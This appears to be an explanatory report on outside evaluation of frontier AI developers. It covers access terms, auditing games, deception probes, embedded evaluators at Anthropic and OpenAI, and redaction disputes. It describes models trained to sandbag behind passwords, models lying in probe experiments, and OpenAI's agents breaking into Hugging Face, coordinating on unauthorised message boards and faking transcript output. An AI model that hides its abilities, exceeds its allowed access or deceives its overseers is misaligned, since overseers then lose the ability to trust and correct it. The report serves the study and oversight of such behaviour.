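None of the eight developers reported letting outside evaluators examine activations before release. Everything in the second column counts as black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definitions. Meta and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models in the comparison, so anyone can inspect them after release, but that is too late to influence the release decision.

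Testing times varied more than depth. OpenAI's longest period, three weeks, is 15 business days, which is less than the Code's figure. The institute gives no period for Anthropic, but Charnock and colleagues found that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also wrote that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer contradicts this, but xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't check its answer with them.

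Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised a few evaluators much deeper access, as described earlier, but those agreements don't change what the companies must offer everyone else who tests their models.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers have tested whether deeper access helps by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. Goyal and colleagues mention one such test, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. A team with access to the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

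*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game with a much less encouraging result. It involved models that hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. A red team built five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of the models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

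In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 from tossing a coin.

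The team correctly flagged one sandbagger from its activations, but the quirks also set off false alarms. Training was more useful, since a single correct worked answer from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Not knowing why the first score was low may matter less for a decision about release. The developer of the invented biology model mainly needs to know how much help the model could give, and training can still reveal that. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging while researchers work on detecting it.

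The first phase gave each member of the blue team roughly a full working week, about as long as some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The game was probably harder than most real evaluations because the red team was trying to fool the investigators. However, passwords are an artificial way to hide an ability, and training may undo them more easily than it would undo sandbagging that a model had developed by itself, which may have made the game easier. The trial and final games involved one blue team and ten models, so the results can't show how often evaluators would succeed in general.

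Evaluators also need to know how to use the access they get. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent various tools for investigating 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to write a wide range of prompts. Some tools that did well when tested separately didn't help the agent. The results suggest that evaluators need better methods as well as more access. They don't prove that white-box access is unnecessary, because a more skilled evaluator might get more out of the models' activations.

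### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor with limited access to a model's internals could make up for it with more data from the model or more computing power. For each combination of access, data and computing power, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that carries out the audit. They used the number of adjustable values in the probe to represent computing power. They repeated this for three tasks.

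The first task was to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and measured how far the probe's estimate was from each model's true gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who has enough of them doesn't need to see inside the model.

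The second task was to catch a cheating developer. Suppose an auditor asks how a model rates a loan applicant, and the developer secretly sends back the rating of a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. The probe had to tell such answers from honest ones, using another 1,500 small models. Goyal and colleagues scored it by the chance that it would rate a random dishonest answer more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

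With only yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data and computing power it had. Access to the model's numerical score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. More data stopped helping much after about 100 queries per model. Faking a whole set of internal values that match the question is harder than sending a plausible false decision. A determined developer might still manage it, and the auditor would then need a more sophisticated probe and many more samples to detect it.

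The third task used four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Researchers had instructed the models to tell the truth or lie about simple factual statements, and the probe had to pick out the lies. The table shows average scores on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
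| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor without internal access could almost match one with access by collecting 30 times as many transcripts. Access to one layer provided nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. Full access improved the score by 0.21 for Mistral's model but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text.

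These figures fell sharply when the probes were tested on new kinds of lie. With all the data and full access, the average score dropped from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on the others. For one kind, in which a model picks a wrong answer under pressure to avoid causing harm, the probes did no better than guessing on two models. More training data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor looking for deception in a new model usually won't know what form it takes, so 0.67 may be a better guide than 0.99 to how well the probes would work in an audit.

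Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources can partly replace one another. Charnock and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutes, although they allow that deeper access can partly offset a short testing period. The experiments support each claim for different questions. More queries can replace internal access when an auditor measures average outputs, but a probe limited to yes-or-no decisions failed to expose the cheating developer no matter how many queries were used.

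These numbers are a weak basis for rules about frontier models. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs. Computing power in the experiment meant the size of the probe, so the results don't show what an evaluator could do with thousands of AI agents writing prompts. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test further training, which was the most useful kind of access in the sandbagging game. Someone with a better probe might do more with the same access. But the comparisons in the contour plots use the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

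Still, the pattern across tasks is a good reason not to set one access rule for every evaluation. A city checking a hiring tool for bias may mostly need to run many queries. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging would do better to ask for permission to train the model.

### Leaks, copies and tests that reach real systems

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) rates different kinds of third-party access against risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts.

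Giving outside researchers access to a model has led to a leak before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta couldn't take it back.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without the weights, by collecting many of the model's answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done it to OpenAI's models. A competitor could collect the answers through an evaluator, because evaluators often get higher usage limits than ordinary customers. Grey-box access adds another risk, because the answer probabilities it provides can reveal details such as a model's size.

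In RUSI's ratings, the most dangerous access is permission to change a model's internals, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Querying a model is among the least dangerous overall, though the report still rates it as a high risk for jailbreaks. Tampering is much less of a concern if the evaluator trains a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, because customers would never use that copy. However, a thief who obtained it would have a model without safeguards.

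The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real examples involve criminals, employees or business contractors rather than evaluators. The ratings and examples are therefore weak evidence that evaluators are especially likely to leak, though they give more support to ordinary precautions, such as passwords that expire when the contract ends.

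Hacking tests are also dangerous because they can reach systems that nobody agreed to test. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but an outside evaluator would also need a capable model with its safeguards off and tools for running code. If the developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the test environment, each might assume that the other is watching for an escape. Hurel and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access and agreeing in advance on how to report incidents. For hacking tests, the two sides should also agree on who can cut off the network connection and check that the cutoff works before the test begins.

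### Keeping both the model and the tests secret

The simplest way to protect a model is to have evaluators work on the developer's premises. They use the developer's computers, can't copy files out and lose access when they finish. The developer can show evaluators activations and internal documents without sending them anywhere. Banks and drug companies already let inspectors work in much this way.

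Working on site doesn't guarantee deep access, though. For METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved.

On-site work also makes the evaluator's tests easier for the developer to see. A developer that keeps her virology questions could spoil the test by training its next model on them, perhaps without meaning to. It could also fix only the weaknesses it has seen her look for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that effective outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", in which the developer protects its model and the evaluator protects her tests.

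The EU's Code addresses this by forbidding signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission. Most of the developers who answered the Future of Life Institute said they kept neither, but evaluators can't easily check this. Google also received the test materials and raw data from Gemini 2.5 Pro's outside testers, and its own experts then rated how serious the results were. The testers may have agreed to this, but it let Google see the tests whether or not it kept logs.

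The developer has a legitimate reason to keep some records. If a criminal steals an evaluator's password, the developer may notice only through unusual activity on the account. Hurel and colleagues recommend monitoring for such activity, and also logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to guard against theft of the model. As a compromise, the developer could record who connected, when and how many queries they sent, while keeping the text encrypted with a key that only the evaluator holds. The developer could then spot a sudden flood of queries, but would probably miss a thief who asked a few dangerous questions.

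A secure enclave could protect both sides at once. It is a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. For the invented biology test, it might work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that asks the questions, grades the answers and releases only the final score. Both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement showing exactly which code is running. Each side checks the signature.
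3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with her questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score with a digital fingerprint of the model, and deletes everything else.

The evaluator tests the model without seeing its weights or revealing her questions to the developer. A fingerprint of the tested model lets her check later whether the released model is the same one, if the developer also provides a trustworthy fingerprint of the released model.

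This works best for tests the evaluator can write in advance. If a score is surprising, she will want to read the transcripts, and the developer may object that they reveal too much. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker. According to Charnock and colleagues, current enclave systems require everyone to be online at the same time, and privacy tools in general need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

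Another option is a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. The developer first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights. The evaluator sends questions, and the developer returns the answers with a mathematical proof that they came from those weights. The evaluator can check the proof without learning the weights. This would prevent the kind of cheating in Goyal and colleagues' second task, but producing these proofs for a large model takes an enormous amount of computing.

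An evaluator can save effort by checking only part of the developer's work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives methods for verifying a statistic that a developer claims about its model. To detect an error of size *g*, the evaluator needs a sample proportional in size to 1/*g*², but she has to run the model on a number of cases proportional only to 1/*g*.

A simplified version shows why this is possible. Suppose the evaluator wants to catch errors of 5 percentage points and sends the developer 400 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points. The developer returns a grade for every answer. It would have to falsify at least 20 of the 400 grades to understate the model's score on this sample by 5 points. If the evaluator runs 59 randomly chosen questions herself, she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false grade (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). This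 check requires the model to give the same answer each time, which the developer can arrange by fixing its random settings.

Several evaluators could share the 400 questions, and each would need to run only a small selection. But the developer has to see all 400 to do its part, so the evaluators would need new questions for the next model.

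## Evaluators working inside developers, and who controls their reports

Embedded evaluators are employees of an outside organisation who work inside a developer and use its internal systems. They can read records that the developer would never share outside the company, and they can ask its staff what those records mean. The developer still decides which records to show them, and it can usually remove confidential passages from their reports. METR has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI under several sets of terms since 2025, and its reports are the best evidence of how much the terms matter.

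### From reviewing arguments to collecting evidence

METR started by reviewing arguments that Anthropic had already written. In its 2025 review of a pilot risk report, METR tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could see what they were taking on trust.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys. Anthropic evidently tolerated this criticism, because it gave METR more access later in the year. However, METR did not examine whether Anthropic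 had been right to leave the private evidence out of its report.

For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR gathered the evidence itself instead of responding to a company's argument. The four participating companies let METR test their internal models, showed it the models' raw reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This matters because a developer can use a model internally long before selling it.

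METR had also begun sending staff to work inside AI developers. In March 2026 it announced that one had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents.

Developers sometimes edited reports of more conventional tests too. In September METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR wrote a summary for the system card, and Anthropic could then edit the summary. METR disclosed this (METR, 2026) and approved the final version, so Anthropic couldn't attribute to METR a claim it had rejected. But readers can't see what changed between the drafts. METR published the summary ten days after Amodei had called for evaluators to be free of editorial control.

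### What a reviewer can say about a redaction

Suppose the developer in the invented biology test removes a paragraph from the outside evaluator's report. If her contract allows it, the evaluator can tell readers about the removal and whether her conclusion depends on the missing paragraph. Otherwise, readers won't know the paragraph existed.

OpenAI imposed the stricter kind of contract in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and that the two organisations couldn't disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

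METR had much better terms for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted far more. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use.

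According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

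Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, but he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The roadmap argument is serious for anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which passages it would have removed for safety alone.

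The missing evidence matters most for METR's forecast. METR said it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but that it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to judge the forecast without that analysis.

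On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), having read both the public and private versions of the August 2026 report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

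This is a strong argument for letting outsiders in, because someone who had read only the public version couldn't have known that it understated the acceleration. Data on unreleased models also changed the estimate. The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR used Anthropic's index of test scores and got 1.9 because it included newer models that the company hadn't launched. Access to this data made METR's estimate better informed, though the redactions left readers unable to check it.

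### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood in late July to investigate how its agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes in unusual detail what they could and couldn't see.

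The two sides had agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what their reasoning was, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another one. OpenAI also chose the period they would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI's public account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of its systems after 13 July. California later accused OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier warning signs, and the investigation wasn't designed to find out whether it had.

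For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way help to reconstruct an attack, but they give a poor idea of how common the behaviour was, because they leave out agents that did nothing suspicious. The investigators pointed out in a second draft that their evidence was incomplete. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Not counting duplicates, the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts.

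If the investigators had left after two days as planned, without the additional records, their report would have been thinner and less reliable. Until the third visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' group projects, when it was actually an agent's name. They eventually found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had no right to the additional records and got them because OpenAI chose to provide them.

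Three people also couldn't read all of it. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. The investigators had to delegate most of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable and which, by their estimate, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Some of the records were also suspect, because at least 96 transcripts contained output that the agents had faked, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed more.

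They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant they couldn't test whether the model would repeat its behaviour. METR thinks a thorough investigation would need the ability to run such tests, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

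OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They said OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

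OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The admission is to their credit, because most readers would never have guessed it. It also identifies a problem that limits on redaction can't solve. Evaluators who need to be invited back may write a gentler report than they otherwise would, even if every sentence in it is true. Readers who know this still can't tell how much to allow for it.

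OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day that the investigators published their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in its report that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication or agreed to check it, so their work isn't an endorsement of the company's account.

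### The September promises and the talks that followed

Amodei called for outside evaluators in September, about two weeks after those reports appeared. Altman promised to match Anthropic, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Evaluators responded on 18 September with a list of what they would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It has five conditions:

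1. Evaluators have full editorial control and no significant other business with the developer, and their payment never depends on what they find.
2. Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
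5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The third condition still leaves developers room to withhold material, because it permits redactions that protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, as well as security, privacy and public safety. Anthropic could argue that its heavy redactions in November met this standard. The signatories want a time limit on the redaction process, which would stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely, but they don't propose an independent referee for disputes about what counts as critical.

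Many signatories work for evaluation organisations, so they were partly describing the terms they would like to work under. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, but some of their organisations later accepted less. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce, signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce made an agreement with OpenAI that provided less access than the fifth condition calls for.

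The White House Accord of late September is a one-page voluntary pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but has no rules on how evaluators should work.

Reuters reported details of the private negotiations in October, in an article carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having a developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban evidently doesn't cover whole organisations, though it could still cover individuals.

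A ban on evaluators working for two companies would be easier to justify than constant supervision. An evaluator can intend to keep a secret and still use it without noticing. Supervision could also prevent some leaks, but an employee is unlikely to criticise her manager's decisions while one of the manager's colleagues is listening.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. One reason for a trial period is that a new evaluator may misunderstand what it sees or handle secrets carelessly. But a developer could also use the trial to find out which evaluators are easy to deal with.

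OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood didn't have the right to disclose this in the summer pilot, so OpenAI had recently departed from its standard practice at least once.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its three tiers of access on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The two tables below compare the terms. They draw on a Reuters article in CNA for Anthropic, and on the statements by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Mowshowitz quotes. A dash means the public accounts give no clear answer.

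| Evaluator | Staff | Duration | Scope | Contact with employees | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 3: METR | 6 | – | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as with colleagues | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| Anthropic, tier 2: no evaluator named | – | – | More information than tier 1 | – | – |
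| Anthropic, tier 1: SecureBio | – | – | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | – | – |
| Anthropic, tier not stated: Faculty | – | – | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | – | – |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | 6 | 4 months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Internal messages; anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or commercial reasons |
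| OpenAI: Goodfire | – | – | Study of models' internals to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Internal messages |
| OpenAI: METR | – | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; possibly a second assessment, of its monitoring | – | Internal messages |
| OpenAI: Transluce | – | – | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | – | Internal messages |

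Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, was still working out its terms when Anthropic announced the partnership in September. Anthropic has said only that its other evaluators have more limited access and publication rights than METR.

| Evaluator | What the developer can redact | Veto over publication | Right to describe redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 3: METR | Narrowly defined categories | No | Yes, and METR can dispute them in public |
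| Anthropic, tier 2: no evaluator named | Some information | No | Yes, and the evaluator can dispute them in public |
| Anthropic, tier 1: SecureBio | – | Yes | – |
| Anthropic, tier not stated: Faculty | – | – | – |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | None reported, but there is a special rule for what employees say | Yes, including the effect on Apollo's conclusions |
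| OpenAI: Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Confidential information | – | OpenAI says evaluators can normally disclose major redactions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the broadest, covering incidents and company practices as well as models, whereas each of OpenAI's evaluators has a particular job. METR has said its report will describe the limits on its access, according to NDTV. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

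Excluding model architecture could affect what METR can conclude. A model's design can help explain how fast it is improving or how easily its overseers can follow its reasoning. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to protect the design, but METR may sometimes have to report a change in a model's behaviour without being able to examine the cause.

OpenAI chose the training run that METR is examining, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR can test versions of the model saved at different stages of the run and examine records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. It may learn more about this run that way than it would from a general look at the company.

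### When an employee's word isn't enough

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system stopped working for two days during training. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it didn't have those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure in writing.

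If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that the company had declined to attest to something and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't report the two-day failure. Readers would know that something was missing, but not how important it was.

The rule is meant to stop a careless remark from becoming a published accusation, which is sensible because the engineer might have misremembered, or confused a planned shutdown with a failure. But OpenAI has the least incentive to attest to the most damaging remarks. Asking for an attestation also reveals that somebody has talked, and if Apollo has spoken to only a few people about the monitoring system, OpenAI could probably work out who it was.

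A better rule might let Apollo publish a remark alongside OpenAI's reply if two employees had confirmed it separately. Journalists often work this way. OpenAI could still correct a mistake, but it couldn't suppress an accurate account by declining to comment.

### What critics say is missing

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly complain that its scope is too narrow. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

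Internal messages can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in an official document. If engineers complain for weeks that a safety test is unreliable, an evaluator who reads their messages will know to examine it without having to guess that it is worth asking about. Messages also contain gossip, personal matters and trade secrets with no bearing on safety, so a developer has some reason to limit access. It could let evaluators search only the channels of the teams they are assessing.

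OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that its evaluators can ask to speak to employees who don't have prior approval. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, argued that the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both replies are partly fair, since four organisations now have access that few outsiders had before. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the terms are narrower than Altman's promise, because Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier, when there were no standards either.

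OpenAI may be measuring itself against its White House Accord commitments rather than a pledge Altman made earlier. It said the agreements support those commitments, according to IT Pro. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, but points out that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge, which was much stronger.

Developers also choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's footnote in the Hugging Face report supports her claim. METR refuses payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it accepts free use of developers' models. KSL reports that METR uses this free access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it would lose more than a single project if a developer stopped cooperating.

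Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what goes on inside models, produces its assessment mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz relays reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He sees the work as closer to a contract for services than to oversight. Such work can make models safer, and Goodfire says it will publish what it learns, but the public shouldn't treat a team that helps to debug a model as an independent judge of it.

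The teams are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. Apollo's project would end in mid-March 2027 if it began the day OpenAI signed the agreements, but the start date isn't public, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on a Russian technology site. METR's November study of Anthropic can't show how well the new arrangements work, because it started before them and McCandlish described it as separate.

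### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's relations with evaluators became more strained in early October, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The reports didn't identify the material or the organisation.

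Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, was the one who named METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

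Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

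OpenAI gave a very different account, saying its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. The full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

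Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and an employee whose job is to talk to evaluators can still give them something he shouldn't. But OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information involved or the rule the researchers broke, so its remaining staff have little guidance on what is safe to say. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expected that, whatever the truth turned out to be, the dismissals would discourage people from speaking.

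Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, since METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements in November. He still criticised the programme as less than the company had promised, calling Altman's words "an awkward overpromise". After the dismissals, employees may also be more cautious because Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has substantive conversations with unapproved staff.

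California's new whistleblower protections don't cover reports to an outside evaluator, so they would do little for an employee in this position. A developer could reassure its staff by giving them a written list of what they may share with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. If the developer later accused someone of breaking the rules, both sides would at least know which rule was in dispute.

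### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may look similar, since both groups work on site, read internal records and get to know the staff.

American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and obstructing them can be a crime. Their agencies can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. A bank can't choose a friendlier examiner or end an inspection that is going badly. METR has no such powers at Anthropic. If the company withheld a document or ended the arrangement, METR's main remedy would be to complain in public.

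Bank examiners normally keep their reports confidential, partly because news of a bad result could cause customers to withdraw their money. METR publishes its conclusions, so people can learn more from it about Anthropic than they could from an examiner about their own bank. But a regulator can act on an examiner's report even if the bank's customers never read it. When METR concluded that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold, it couldn't order the company to do anything. Its influence depended on other people reading the report and putting pressure on Anthropic, so editorial control matters much more for an AI evaluator than for a bank examiner.

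An evaluator with a legal right to work inside a developer wouldn't have to soften a report to be invited back, but could still become too sympathetic to the developer. This can happen to examiners who spend years in one bank, and regulators rotate them partly for that reason. The audit law in Illinois could make auditors more independent of developers, depending on who picks the auditor and who decides what the auditor can see. If the developer does both, the auditor would still have a strong reason not to offend it.

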